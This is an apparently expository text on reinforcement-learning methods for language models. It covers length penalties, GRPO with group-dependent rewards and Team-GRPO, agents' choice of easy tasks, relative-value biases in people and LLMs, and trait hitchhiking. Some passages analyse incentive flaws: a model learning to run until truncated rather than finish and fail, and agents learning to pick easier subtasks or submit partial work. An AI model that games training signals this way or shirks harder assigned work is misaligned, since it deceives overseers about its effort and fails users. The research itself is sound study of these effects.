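A reasoning model's response may reach the length limit because the problem is hard. *DAPO* therefore first tried leaving truncated responses out of the loss, which raised accuracy on the AIME from 30 to 36 per cent. It later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows gradually to −1 at the limit of 20,480, which raised accuracy from 38 to 41 per cent. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. For correct answers, *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies a similar penalty by the success rate on the problem, so long solutions to hard problems lose little, while wrong answers receive the full penalty.

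Truncation does more damage when a model acts as an agent over many turns. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used group-centred advantages to train a 4-billion-parameter model to repair scientific software, with at most 50 turns and about 65,000 tokens per attempt. In a run that counted truncated attempts as failures, the average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then fell to 0.08. The model had learned to write less in each turn, going from 1,125 tokens to 327. This didn't help it finish, because it used more turns and hit the turn limit more often, and so it received more of the penalties that had taught it to write less.

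Geng and colleagues then kept the rewards of truncated attempts in the group average but removed their tokens from the loss. The average reward rose from 0.49 to 0.91, the share of truncated attempts fell from 29 to 2 per cent, and the length of each turn stayed about the same. These were single runs with different starting rewards, but the difference is large. They also switched off *DAPO*'s length penalty after finding that, in one run, 119 of the 142 attempts it penalised had already failed.

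Leaving truncated attempts out gives them an advantage of zero, while an attempt that finishes and fails gets a negative advantage whenever another in its group succeeds. A model could therefore learn to keep going until it is cut off when it is likely to fail a task. Truncation fell in Geng and colleagues' runs, so this incentive didn't prevail there.

### Prompts that the model never solves

When answers are scored 1 or 0 and compared within a group, a prompt that the model never solves gives no training signal. Any other term in the reward can provide one. If the trainer also awards a point for format, or a reward model adds a score for style, the model learns formatting or style from these prompts but doesn't learn to solve them.

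A length penalty teaches brevity in the same way. For four wrong answers of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, Kimi k1.5's formula with standardisation gives advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. Xiang and colleagues' penalty is smallest when every answer is wrong, but after standardisation the shortest answer still gets an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34, the same as on a prompt that the model always solves.

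Learning to stop early saves tokens on problems the model cannot solve, but it can also prevent the model from finding a solution. Suppose half of the attempts are long and 1 per cent of these succeed, while short attempts never do. If the length penalty is 0.001 larger for long attempts, their average reward is still higher, so centred advantages favour them. But 96 per cent of groups of eight contain no success. In nearly all of these, dividing by the spread turns the difference of 0.001 into advantages of around +1 for short attempts and −1 for long ones. Averaged over all groups, the standardised update makes long attempts rarer. Penalising length only in correct answers avoids this. So does making the penalty proportional to the success rate with no minimum, because the penalty is then zero when every answer is wrong. *PACE* (2026) scales its penalty by the success rate before standardising.

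Dividing by response length can instead make responses to unsolved prompts longer. If the baseline is the group mean, all the advantages on these prompts are zero, so the division has no effect. If the baseline is a batch mean of 0.5, every wrong answer has a centred advantage of −0.5, and the effects would normally average out over the model's responses. The division pushes short answers down more strongly than long ones, so the model learns to write longer wrong answers. The same happens in PPO if the critic overestimates the chance of success.

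## What happens when each answer's reward depends on the other answers?

When each answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, subtracting the group's average reward can change what the model learns. Each answer then affects its own baseline by changing the other answers' rewards, so GRPO favours answers that lower those rewards. This can remove most or all of the effect of a diversity bonus. The problem does not arise with ordinary rewards, which depend on one response alone.

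### Rewards for a set of answers

Developers use group-dependent rewards partly because training on quality alone makes a model repeat itself. NoveltyBench counts how many of ten answers to an open-ended prompt really differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that GRPO cut this number from 5.28 to 2.08 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The rewards come in several kinds:

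- A diversity reward favours answers that differ from the others. Li and colleagues multiply each answer's quality by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two gets a factor of 2/3 and the other two jokes get 1.
- A coverage reward depends on whether at least one answer in a set is right.
- A distribution-matching reward is highest when the model gives each answer as often as a target requires, for example as often as people do in a survey.
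- A win rate is the share of the other answers that a judge ranks below this one.

### How an answer changes its own baseline

A valid baseline must be independent of the response being scored. With a diversity bonus, the average of the other responses' rewards no longer meets this requirement, because an unusual response also raises the others' bonuses. This raises the baseline that the trainer subtracts from the unusual response's own reward.

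In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao and colleagues calculate the result for any reward that treats the other $G-1$ responses alike. They define two quantities for an answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 \mid y_1 = y], \qquad \mathrm{ext}(y) = \sum_{j=2}^{G} \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid y_1 = y].$$

The first is the reward that $y$ can expect for itself. The second, its *externality*, is the total reward that the other responses can expect when $y$ is in their group. Up to a positive factor, the expected update is

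$$g_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\big(\mathrm{own}(y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Let $\alpha$ be the weight on each other answer's reward when an answer's own reward has weight 1. Maximising the group's average reward requires $\alpha = +1$, which credits an answer for its effect on every reward in the group. If the baseline doesn't depend on the group, $\alpha = 0$ and only the answer's own reward counts. RLOO subtracts the average of the other $G-1$ rewards, so $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$. GRPO with centring alone has the same $\alpha$, since its advantage is RLOO's multiplied by a constant.

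The group baseline therefore reverses the sign of an answer's effect on the others. In a group of two, $\alpha$ is −1, so lowering the second answer's reward by one point counts as much as raising the first answer's by one point. Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament, because each answer's payoff is its reward minus the average reward of the others, and these payoffs add to zero. They compare it to evolution in small populations, where selection depends on relative success and can favour spite.

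With an ordinary reward, $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ is the same for every answer, because one solution to a mathematics problem can't change whether another is correct. A constant doesn't change the expected update, so the value of $\alpha$ doesn't matter. The advantages in a group still add up to zero, but that alone doesn't make the answers compete.

### Two good answers

Suppose the reward for each of two answers is $q(1+2d)$, where $q$ is the answer's quality and $d$ is the distance between the two answers, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are completely different.

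| Pair of answers | Rewards | Group-centred advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Different, quality 0.8 and 0.8 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 0 and 0 |
| The same, quality 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| Different, quality 0.8 and 0.6 | 2.4 and 1.8 | +0.3 and −0.3 |
| Nearly the same, quality 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.6 | +0.1 and −0.1 |

Two different good answers get three times the reward of two copies of one good answer, but neither pair produces an update. When one answer is better than the other, the bonus does harm, because training pushes the weaker answer down three times as hard if it differs from the stronger one. A larger bonus makes this worse. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the values in the last two rows into ±1 and leaves those in the first two at zero.

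Larger groups preserve part of the bonus. Suppose each answer gets a bonus for its average distance from the others, whatever its quality. Each distance then adds equally to the rewards of two answers, so an answer's effect on the others equals its effect on itself. The true objective gives the bonus a weight of $1+1=2$, while GRPO gives it $1-1/(G-1)$. The share that GRPO keeps is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)},$$

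which is zero for two responses, a third for four and three sevenths for eight. It never reaches one half, because in very large groups $\alpha$ approaches 0, not +1.

### Where training settles

Gao and colleagues tested the theorem on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. They asked it to choose one of four options, with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and gave each response a bonus equal to the share of the other responses that chose differently. The theory predicts the probabilities each method settles on. The last column gives the average reward, including the bonus, that follows from those probabilities.

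| Method | Best option | Second | Third | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 responses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 1.16 |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 1.23 |
| No group baseline | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 1.25 |
| True objective | 54% | 29% | 14% | 4% | 1.32 |

In all 12 runs that had a prediction, the model's probabilities after 500 training steps were close to it, with errors over the four options adding up to at most 1.8 percentage points. In this case, subtracting the group mean thus left the model with less of the reward that the trainer was trying to maximise than using no group baseline.

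### Matching the answers to a survey

The same effect can make a model ignore minority opinions. GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the share of people in each country who gave each answer. Gao and colleagues asked the 9-billion-parameter model to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. With $t(y)$ for the share of people who gave answer $y$, the reward was

$$r_i = 2t(y_i) - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i].$$

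The second term is a penalty for giving the same answer as the other responses. The average reward is highest when the model's distribution equals $t$. But in a group of two, either both responses receive the penalty or neither does, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The first response's advantage is then $t(y_1)-t(y_2)$, which is positive whenever it gives the more popular answer. If a country is split 60 to 40, training leads the model to give the majority answer every time.

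Training ran for 200 steps, and testing used 510 new questions. Before training, the squared error between the model's distribution and the human one was 0.20. GRPO with two responses raised it to 0.49, and on 97 per cent of the test items at least nine tenths of the model's answers agreed with each other. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help GRPO, which then had an error of 0.51. Training without a group baseline lowered the error to 0.13, and a corrected method, Team-GRPO, lowered it to 0.08.

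With groups of four or eight responses, GRPO's error was 0.18, only slightly lower than without training. The theory explains why larger groups don't solve the problem. If people's answers are split 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent, a model trained by GRPO with groups of eight should eventually give the most popular answer 67.5 per cent of the time, the second most popular 32.5 per cent, and the others never.

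Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found a related correction before Gao and colleagues published theirs. They doubled the penalty for repeated answers to account for the missing effect of each answer on the rest of the group's rewards. Without a group baseline, the average update is then exactly right. Subtracting the group mean adds a push towards fewer distinct answers, proportional to $1/G$. This push matters little in the groups of 64 that Arabi and colleagues used. Gao and colleagues tested the same reward in smaller groups. With four responses, the error was 0.096, compared with 0.074 for Team-GRPO. With eight, there was no clear difference.

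Arabi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on prompts that stated the target distribution. When asked to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time, the model had a 68 per cent probability of answering heads before training and 4 per cent after. In a separate run on survey questions and draws from an urn, training removed 80 to 92 per cent of the error beyond sampling noise, but lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 2.1 points.

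Keeping only the sign of each advantage worked about as well as using its full size for common outcomes, but badly for rare ones. With signs alone, an outcome with a target of 0.1 per cent keeps a positive average advantage until the model produces it about 1.1 per cent of the time. On distributions with many rare outcomes, the final error was 0.60 with signs and 0.10 with full-sized advantages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

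### Crediting an answer with what it adds

Team-GRPO compares the whole group with the same group minus one response. Let $R(S)$ be the total reward of a set $S$, computed as if it were the whole group. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = R(S) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(S \setminus \{y_i\}),$$

or $G$ times the change that the response makes to the group's average reward. The first term includes its effect on the others. The second is a valid baseline, because the trainer recomputes those rewards as if the response had never existed.

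Suppose a group contains three copies of an answer with quality 1 and one different answer with quality 0.2, and each gets the same kind of bonus as in the four-option test. The copies score 1.33 each and the different answer scores 1.2, for an average of 1.3. GRPO gives the different answer an advantage of −0.1 because it scores below average. Without that answer, the three copies would get no bonus and average 1, so Team-GRPO gives it an advantage of $4 \times (1.3-1) = +1.2$, and each copy −0.4.

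In a group of two, removing one response leaves only one, so there is no diversity to measure. Gao and colleagues instead add the two rewards and subtract an estimate of that total, based on the other response and the rest of the batch. In the earlier example, two different good answers have a combined reward of 4.8, and two copies have a combined reward of 1.6. If the estimate is 3.2, each of the different answers gets +1.6 and each copy gets −1.6.

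The correction needs no extra model calls when rewards are built from pairwise distances, but it needs one more call for each response when a judge scores the group as a whole. Team-GRPO's updates are also noisier than RLOO's, with 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance for the groups of four or more that Gao and colleagues examined. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but does not remove GRPO's bias.

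### When a larger bonus is enough

Sometimes a developer can keep GRPO and increase the bonus. For a bonus that both members of a pair share equally, the right multiplier is $2(G-1)/(G-2)$, where $G$ is the group size. This is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. In the group with three copies, tripling the bonus gives GRPO advantages of +0.9 and −0.3, in the same proportion as Team-GRPO's. The larger bonus also moved the trained model almost exactly to the true optimum in the four-option test. No multiplier works for groups of two, because the bonus has no effect there.

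A reward that multiplies quality by distance is harder to repair. A good answer and a poor one get different bonuses for the same distance, so a larger bonus also strengthens the competition over quality. No multiplier matches the true objective exactly. In Gao and colleagues' calculations, the best multiplier reached on average 11 per cent of the optimal reward in groups of two responses, 89 per cent in groups of four and 96 per cent in groups of eight.

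A test of this kind of reward on NoveltyBench used $q(1+2d)$, with three runs for each group size. Utility in the table is the sum of the distinct answers' quality, with later answers counting for less.

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, 2 responses | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 responses | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
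| GRPO, 8 responses | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 responses | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

A user who wants a single answer would be better off with GRPO, but a model trained with it repeats itself more when asked for several. When asked ten times for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two gave 23 as its answer seven times, while the one trained with Team-GRPO named six different primes.

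Group baselines can preserve diversity. With eight responses and no division by the standard deviation, Li and colleagues' own reward produced 5.49 distinct answers, slightly more than the untrained model's 5.28. This may be because their reward gives nothing to an answer that every other response repeats, whereas $q(1+2d)$ still gives it a third of the maximum. Dividing by the standard deviation cut the number to 3.35, which Li and colleagues attribute to the division magnifying noise in small reward differences.

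### One reward for the whole group

If a trainer gives every response in a group the same credit for *pass@k*, which measures whether at least one of $k$ answers is right, GRPO learns nothing, because it learns only from differences in reward within a group. Arabi and colleagues had the same problem when they scored how well a whole group matched its target. They then split 256 responses into four subgroups and compared the subgroups' scores, but the typical error was the same at the end of training as at the start.

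*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) solves this for coverage by averaging the best reward in every subset of $k$ answers. If one of four answers is right and $k$ is 2, three of the six pairs contain it, so the estimate is 0.5. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a version whose advantages average zero, designed to make training more stable. Gao and colleagues show that both methods and the diversity bonus in *SetPO* (2026) are special cases of Team-GRPO.

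Coverage also changes which prompts matter. With a success rate of $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a small improvement in $p$ is weighted by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k=8$, this weight is 5.6 at a success rate of 5 per cent and 0.06 at 50 per cent, a ratio of about 90. Dividing by the standard deviation also favours the harder prompt, but by a factor of at most 2.3.

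In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) reward a set of answers for its average correctness multiplied by the diversity of its reasoning strategies. They score many overlapping subsets and credit each answer with the average advantage of the subsets that contain it. A wrong answer can therefore get a positive advantage if it uses a new strategy. The method raised pass@k on mathematics tests by up to 20 per cent, but it must sample more responses than each subset contains. Gao and colleagues calculate that ordinary GRPO would settle on one correct strategy, so its score on this reward would fall from 67 per cent of the optimum with groups of two responses to 44 per cent with groups of eight.

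A simpler option for pass@k is to divide one point among the correct answers in a group instead of giving each a full point. GRPO then reaches the optimum at every group size tested.

### Win rates within the group

Rivalry is harmless when the reward is a win rate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, compare every pair of images in a group and give image $i$ the reward

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j],$$

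the share of the other images that it beats. Each pair has one winner, so the win rates in a group always add up to $G/2$ and average one half. The group mean is therefore a constant, which makes it a valid baseline again. Team-GRPO would be useless here, since no answer can change the group's average reward. If a trainer adds a win rate to an ordinary reward, however, GRPO gives the win rate $G/(G-1)$ times its intended weight, which is double in a group of two.

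Because the average reward is fixed, it can't show whether the model is improving. A good answer may win 90 per cent of its comparisons early in training and only half once the other answers are equally good. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game that a policy plays against itself. If a true reward explains the judges' preferences, the game leads to the best policy for that reward. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward can represent their preferences, and the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. The paper's guarantee for such cycles applies to the average of the policies over training, so the final policy may still favour one answer.

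Researchers usually choose win rates because separate scores are too close together. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's repeated scores for the same response varied about as much as its scores for different responses in a group. Instead of comparing every pair, they rank responses against a reference answer and then hold a knockout tournament, which they report is nearly as accurate. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compares each response with one randomly chosen member of its group.

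Wang and colleagues trained an image generator with separate scores and with win rates. With separate scores, the reward kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark, depending on the reward model. On a test of how well images follow their prompts, the generator scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training with the best separate scorer, and 69.5 after training with win rates. The two methods used different judges, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the win rates.

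Like ranks from a reward model, win rates ignore how much better one answer is than another. When a judge ranks eight responses consistently, the best one gets a standardised advantage of +1.53, however small its lead. The benefit of using win rates depends on the judge comparing two answers more reliably than it scores each one separately. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that, in groups of two, standardised GRPO already reduces any reward to a win or a loss.

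## Can a model learn to prefer easy tasks?

A model can learn to prefer easy tasks only if its actions determine which task it attempts, so it can't learn this when the trainer picks every prompt. When an agent chooses its own subtask, approach or stopping point, and success earns the same reward whichever option it takes, training favours the option at which it succeeds more often. Absolute and relative scores usually teach the same preference, though relative scores give the choice no credit under some ways of grouping attempts.

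When the trainer chooses the prompts, GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy ones doesn't make the model prefer easy tasks. Practice on easy tasks can also help with hard ones. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model on the easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised its score on the hard tasks by 60.1 points.

### An easy bug and a hard one

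Suppose an agent begins each episode by choosing one of two bugs to fix. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the easy bug and 30 per cent on the hard one, and it gets a reward of 1 for fixing either. At first it chooses each bug half the time, so its average reward is 0.6. The table shows the centred advantages in large groups.

| Attempts compared | Easy, fixed | Easy, failed | Easy, average | Hard, fixed | Hard, failed | Hard, average |
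|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes from the same start | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Only attempts at the same bug | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |

Comparing all episodes teaches the agent to choose the easy bug. If it does so with probability $e = \sigma(v)$, the expected update to $v$ is $e(1-e)(0.9-0.3)$, which is positive until the agent always chooses the easy bug. Absolute scores give the same expected update, so the preference comes from rewarding both fixes equally, not from the comparison. If the reward for fixing the hard bug is $R$, choosing it yields $0.3R$ on average, and training favours it only when $R$ is above 3.

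Dividing by the group's spread can stop a higher reward for the hard bug from teaching the agent to choose it. In a group of two, standardising preserves only which attempt scored higher. For any $R$ above 1, when the two attempts choose different bugs, the easy one scores higher 63 per cent of the time and the hard one 30 per cent. Even a reward of 100 would therefore not be enough. In very large groups the divisor hardly varies, so the agent again learns to choose the hard bug if $R$ is above 3.

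The agent may also give up on a task that practice would have made worthwhile. Suppose fixing the hard bug gives a reward of 2, and practice would raise the success rate to 60 per cent. The average reward for trying the hard bug would then be 1.2, more than the 0.9 for the easy one. But the average is only 0.6 at the start, so training makes the agent choose the hard bug less often. Once the agent chooses it 1 per cent of the time, only 8 per cent of groups of eight contain an attempt at it, and the agent gets almost no practice.

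If the trainer compares only attempts at the same bug, the choice of bug gets no credit on average, whatever the reward for fixing either one. This could happen if the trainer treated each chosen subtask as a new prompt and formed groups from there. Fixing the hard bug gets +0.7 and fixing the easy one only +0.1, but the frequent failures on the hard bug cancel the extra reward. The average for each bug is a valid baseline for the steps after the choice, but not for the choice itself, because that average depends on which bug the agent chose.

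The same applies to deciding when to stop. Suppose an agent can either submit a partial solution for a reward of 0.6 or try to finish, with an equal chance of earning 1 or 0. Trying to finish earns 0.5 on average, so training teaches the agent to submit the partial solution.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Ordinary GRPO gives every step of an episode the same advantage, so a useless step in a successful episode gets as much credit as the step that solved the task. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, add a comparison between individual steps. Their method, GiGPO, runs several episodes from the same start, finds states that occur more than once, such as the same page of search results, and groups the actions that the agent took there. The advantage of action $a_t$ in episode $i$ is

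$$A(a_t^{(i)}) = A^E(\tau_i) + \omega\,A^S(a_t^{(i)}).$$

The episode term $A^E$ compares the episode's total reward with that of the other episodes. The step term $A^S$ compares the discounted reward after the action with the discounted rewards after other actions taken from the same state. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1.

In one episode of a WebShop example, the agent clicks on the wrong item, returns to the results page, clicks on the right item and buys it. In another, it moves on to the next page of results and fails. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9 and the purchase comes one step after the right click, the discounted rewards are 0.90 for the right click, 0.73 for the wrong one and 0 for moving on. Subtracting their mean gives step advantages of +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. GRPO would give both clicks in the successful episode the same advantage.

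This grouping keeps the credit for choosing a task, because the group forms at the state before the choice and contains attempts at both options. However, the discount favours quick tasks. If the hard bug takes eight steps longer than the easy one and each step multiplies the reward by 0.95, the reward for the hard bug must be more than $3/0.95^8$, or about 4.5, for it to score higher in the centred step comparison.

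Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with eight episodes per group on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO, centred | GiGPO, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% | 86.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% | 65.0% |
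| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% | 72.8% |

Removing either the episode term or the step term lowered performance substantially, but choosing between centring and standardising mattered much less. The extra calculations took about half a second in a training iteration of about six minutes.

GiGPO depends on states recurring. In the ALFWorld run that Feng and colleagues examined, more than 65 per cent of states recurred. If none recur, the step term is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the matching rule more loosely, as grouping states that have the same meaning. *State2State* (2026) uses GiGPO as an alternative to GRPO to test whether its earlier stage of training still helps when each step already gets its own credit.

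These gains show that step-level comparisons help agents complete assigned tasks. Both benchmarks set the goal, so the results don't show whether an agent would choose an easy goal over a hard one.

### The pull of an easier subgoal

There is little direct evidence that reinforcement learning makes agents choose easier work. The closest experiment is in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on ALFWorld without training them on it. Three were *decision models*, which choose among given options and assign each a probability, and three were general language models that answered the same questions.

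Some tasks had two subgoals that the agent could complete in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. Others required a fixed order, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. A decision model called JEV completed 70.8 per cent of the tasks that allowed either order and 14.7 per cent of those that required a fixed order. In many failures, the agent put the object down without first heating, cooling or cleaning it.

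To test whether the easier subgoal caused these failures, Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an unprepared object. JEV gave a 63.8 per cent probability to putting the object down and 14.6 per cent to actions towards preparing it. When the researchers removed the placement subgoal from the instructions, these figures changed to 2.5 and 77.6 per cent. All six models shifted in the same direction. They could therefore identify the necessary step, but gave it less probability when an easier subgoal was available. A hint to consider the order of the subgoals changed success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points.

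The experiment didn't compare the models before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that relative rewards, or reinforcement learning in general, caused this pull. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that training on complete tasks can counteract it. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO, completed 84.5 per cent of cleaning tasks and 78.2 per cent of heating tasks, but only 53.5 per cent of tasks with two objects in any order. When the reward requires a hot mug, the shortcut of putting down a cold one earns nothing, whereas the easy bug in the earlier example does earn a reward.

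JEV was also useful in training, despite its own poor choices. After each episode, Liu and colleagues asked it whether each action had helped. They centred its answers within the group and added them to GRPO's advantages. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 82.9 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 86.8 per cent of those with a fixed order. When they instead asked JEV whether the task would succeed after each action, the overall rate was only 69.3 per cent, below GRPO's 72.8. JEV gives nearly the same score to every action in an episode when asked that question, so the scores don't separate useful steps from useless ones as its answers about each action's contribution do.

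### How people carry values from one choice to another

Psychologists have studied a related mistake in people, who learn how good an option is compared with its usual alternatives and then misjudge it when comparing it with new ones. These experiments concern how a learner encodes the value of an option, but GRPO updates don't store an advantage as the value of a task.

In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017), people chose repeatedly between two symbols, each with its own chance of a small payment. After every choice, they saw the outcomes of both symbols. After learning two such pairs, they chose between symbols from different pairs.

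In the clearest test, 21 people learned to choose between symbols shown in pairs. Symbol A gave a reward 60 per cent of the time, and the other symbol in its pair 10 per cent. Symbol C gave a reward 80 per cent of the time, and the other symbol in its pair 70 per cent. People learned to choose A and C within their pairs, but on their first choice between A and C, they preferred A, although C gave rewards more often. In two earlier experiments, with 30 and 24 people, participants chose between symbols that gave rewards equally often and preferred the one that had been paired with a much worse symbol.

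Klein and colleagues argue that policy-gradient learning can't explain this, because the learner would need a new policy for the new pair and would start by choosing at random. That is true if it stores a separate policy for each pair. But it could instead store one score per symbol and choose according to the difference between the scores. If the scores start equal, the first expected update raises A's score by $0.25 \times (0.6-0.1) = 0.125$ and C's by $0.25 \times (0.8-0.7) = 0.025$, before multiplying by the learning rate. The learner would then prefer A to C, as people did.

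Any valid baseline gives this result, so a language model that learns to choose among tasks in separate sets could choose badly when tasks from different sets appear together. None of the experiments in this section tested this in a model trained with GRPO.

People also misjudge options when the sums of money differ. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, gave 60 people four pairs of symbols, with gains or losses of either €1 or 10 cents. In each pair, the better symbol had a good outcome 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. A final test combined symbols from all the pairs. People chose the better 10-cent symbol, worth 7.5 cents on average, 71 per cent of the times it appeared, but chose the worse €1 symbol, worth 25 cents on average, only 41 per cent of the time. They also chose a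 symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average more often than one that gained 2.5 cents. A mixture of absolute and relative values described their choices best, so they still took some account of the absolute amounts.

Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) found that making options easier to compare helped people choose within the original pairs but could hurt their choices between options from different pairs. This is a drawback of relative learning for any agent that will later face new combinations of tasks.

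Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) dispute the relative-value explanation in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*. They ran nine tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six earlier datasets, including some from Klein and Bavard's teams. A model that combined ordinary reward learning with a tendency to repeat past choices fitted the data better than the relative-value models they tested. The two explanations are hard to separate because people learn to choose an option more consistently when the alternative is much worse. Klein and colleagues had checked for an effect of repetition and found none in the comparisons that showed the bias. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* offers another explanation, that people find reaching their goal rewarding in itself, whatever the external reward.

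### Language models and slot machines

Language models make similar mistakes when they learn from examples in a prompt. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave models a choice between slot machines and told them to win as much money as possible. Eight machines with average payouts from $15 to $36 appeared in four fixed pairs. After 20 rounds, the models chose between all possible pairs without further feedback, but the prompt still listed every earlier payout. The researchers ran the test 30 times with each model.

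GPT-4 Turbo often chose a machine that had been the better one in its pair over a machine that paid about $3 more but had been the worse one in a different pair. The bias grew when the prompt stated how much more or less each machine had paid than its partner. With that wording, Llama-2-70B chose a $33 machine over an $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing.

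*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) is a larger study, covering five tasks and four models in 1,200 runs. Stating the comparisons explicitly raised accuracy within the original pairs or triplets from 74.6 to 81.5 per cent, but lowered it in the final test from 77.1 to 73.4 per cent. The models as a group showed a significant bias in two of the five tasks when given a neutral list of payouts, and in four when given explicit comparisons.

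These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The experiments never changed the models' weights, so they are weak evidence about what relative rewards teach during training. The bias appeared even in Gemma-7B, a model with no training beyond text prediction. When the prompt included explicit comparisons, 91 per cent of its choices went to the machine that had usually beaten its partner, compared with 62.5 per cent if it had always chosen the higher-paying machine.

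## Which unrewarded traits spread under relative rewards?

An unrewarded trait spreads when responses that show it score higher, on average, than other responses to the same prompt. A trait that is merely common on easy prompts gains nothing from the high scores there. Absolute scores have the same average effect, so centring scores on the group's average doesn't change which traits spread. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can change this, because it alters how much each prompt counts.

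Animal breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change others. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) retells this case and uses the term *trait hitchhiking* for the same effect in language models. It describes the effect with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for evolutionary biology.

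### The Price equation

Let $s(x,y)$ measure how strongly response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows a trait. For example, $s$ could be 1 if the response contains a numbered list and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level $T$ is the average of $s$ over prompts and the policy's responses. A training step multiplies the probability of each response by

$$\omega(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

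The new level is therefore the old policy's average of $\omega s$. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, so $\omega$ averages 1, and

$$T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Suppose half of all responses contain a list, and a training step multiplies the probability of these responses by 1.1 on average and the probability of the others by 0.9. The covariance between containing a list and the multiplier is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, so the share of responses with lists rises from 50 to 55 per cent.

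The full equation has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$, for traits whose score changes even when the response stays the same. A list is still a list whichever policy wrote it, so the term is zero here. It can be nonzero for a trait measured inside the network, because training may change how the network represents the same text.

### Only rivals on the same prompt count

A training step doesn't change how often the trainer asks each prompt, and the probabilities of the responses to each prompt still add up to 1. So $\omega$ averages 1 on every prompt separately, and differences between prompts drop out of the covariance:

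$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_y(\omega, s \mid x)\big].$$

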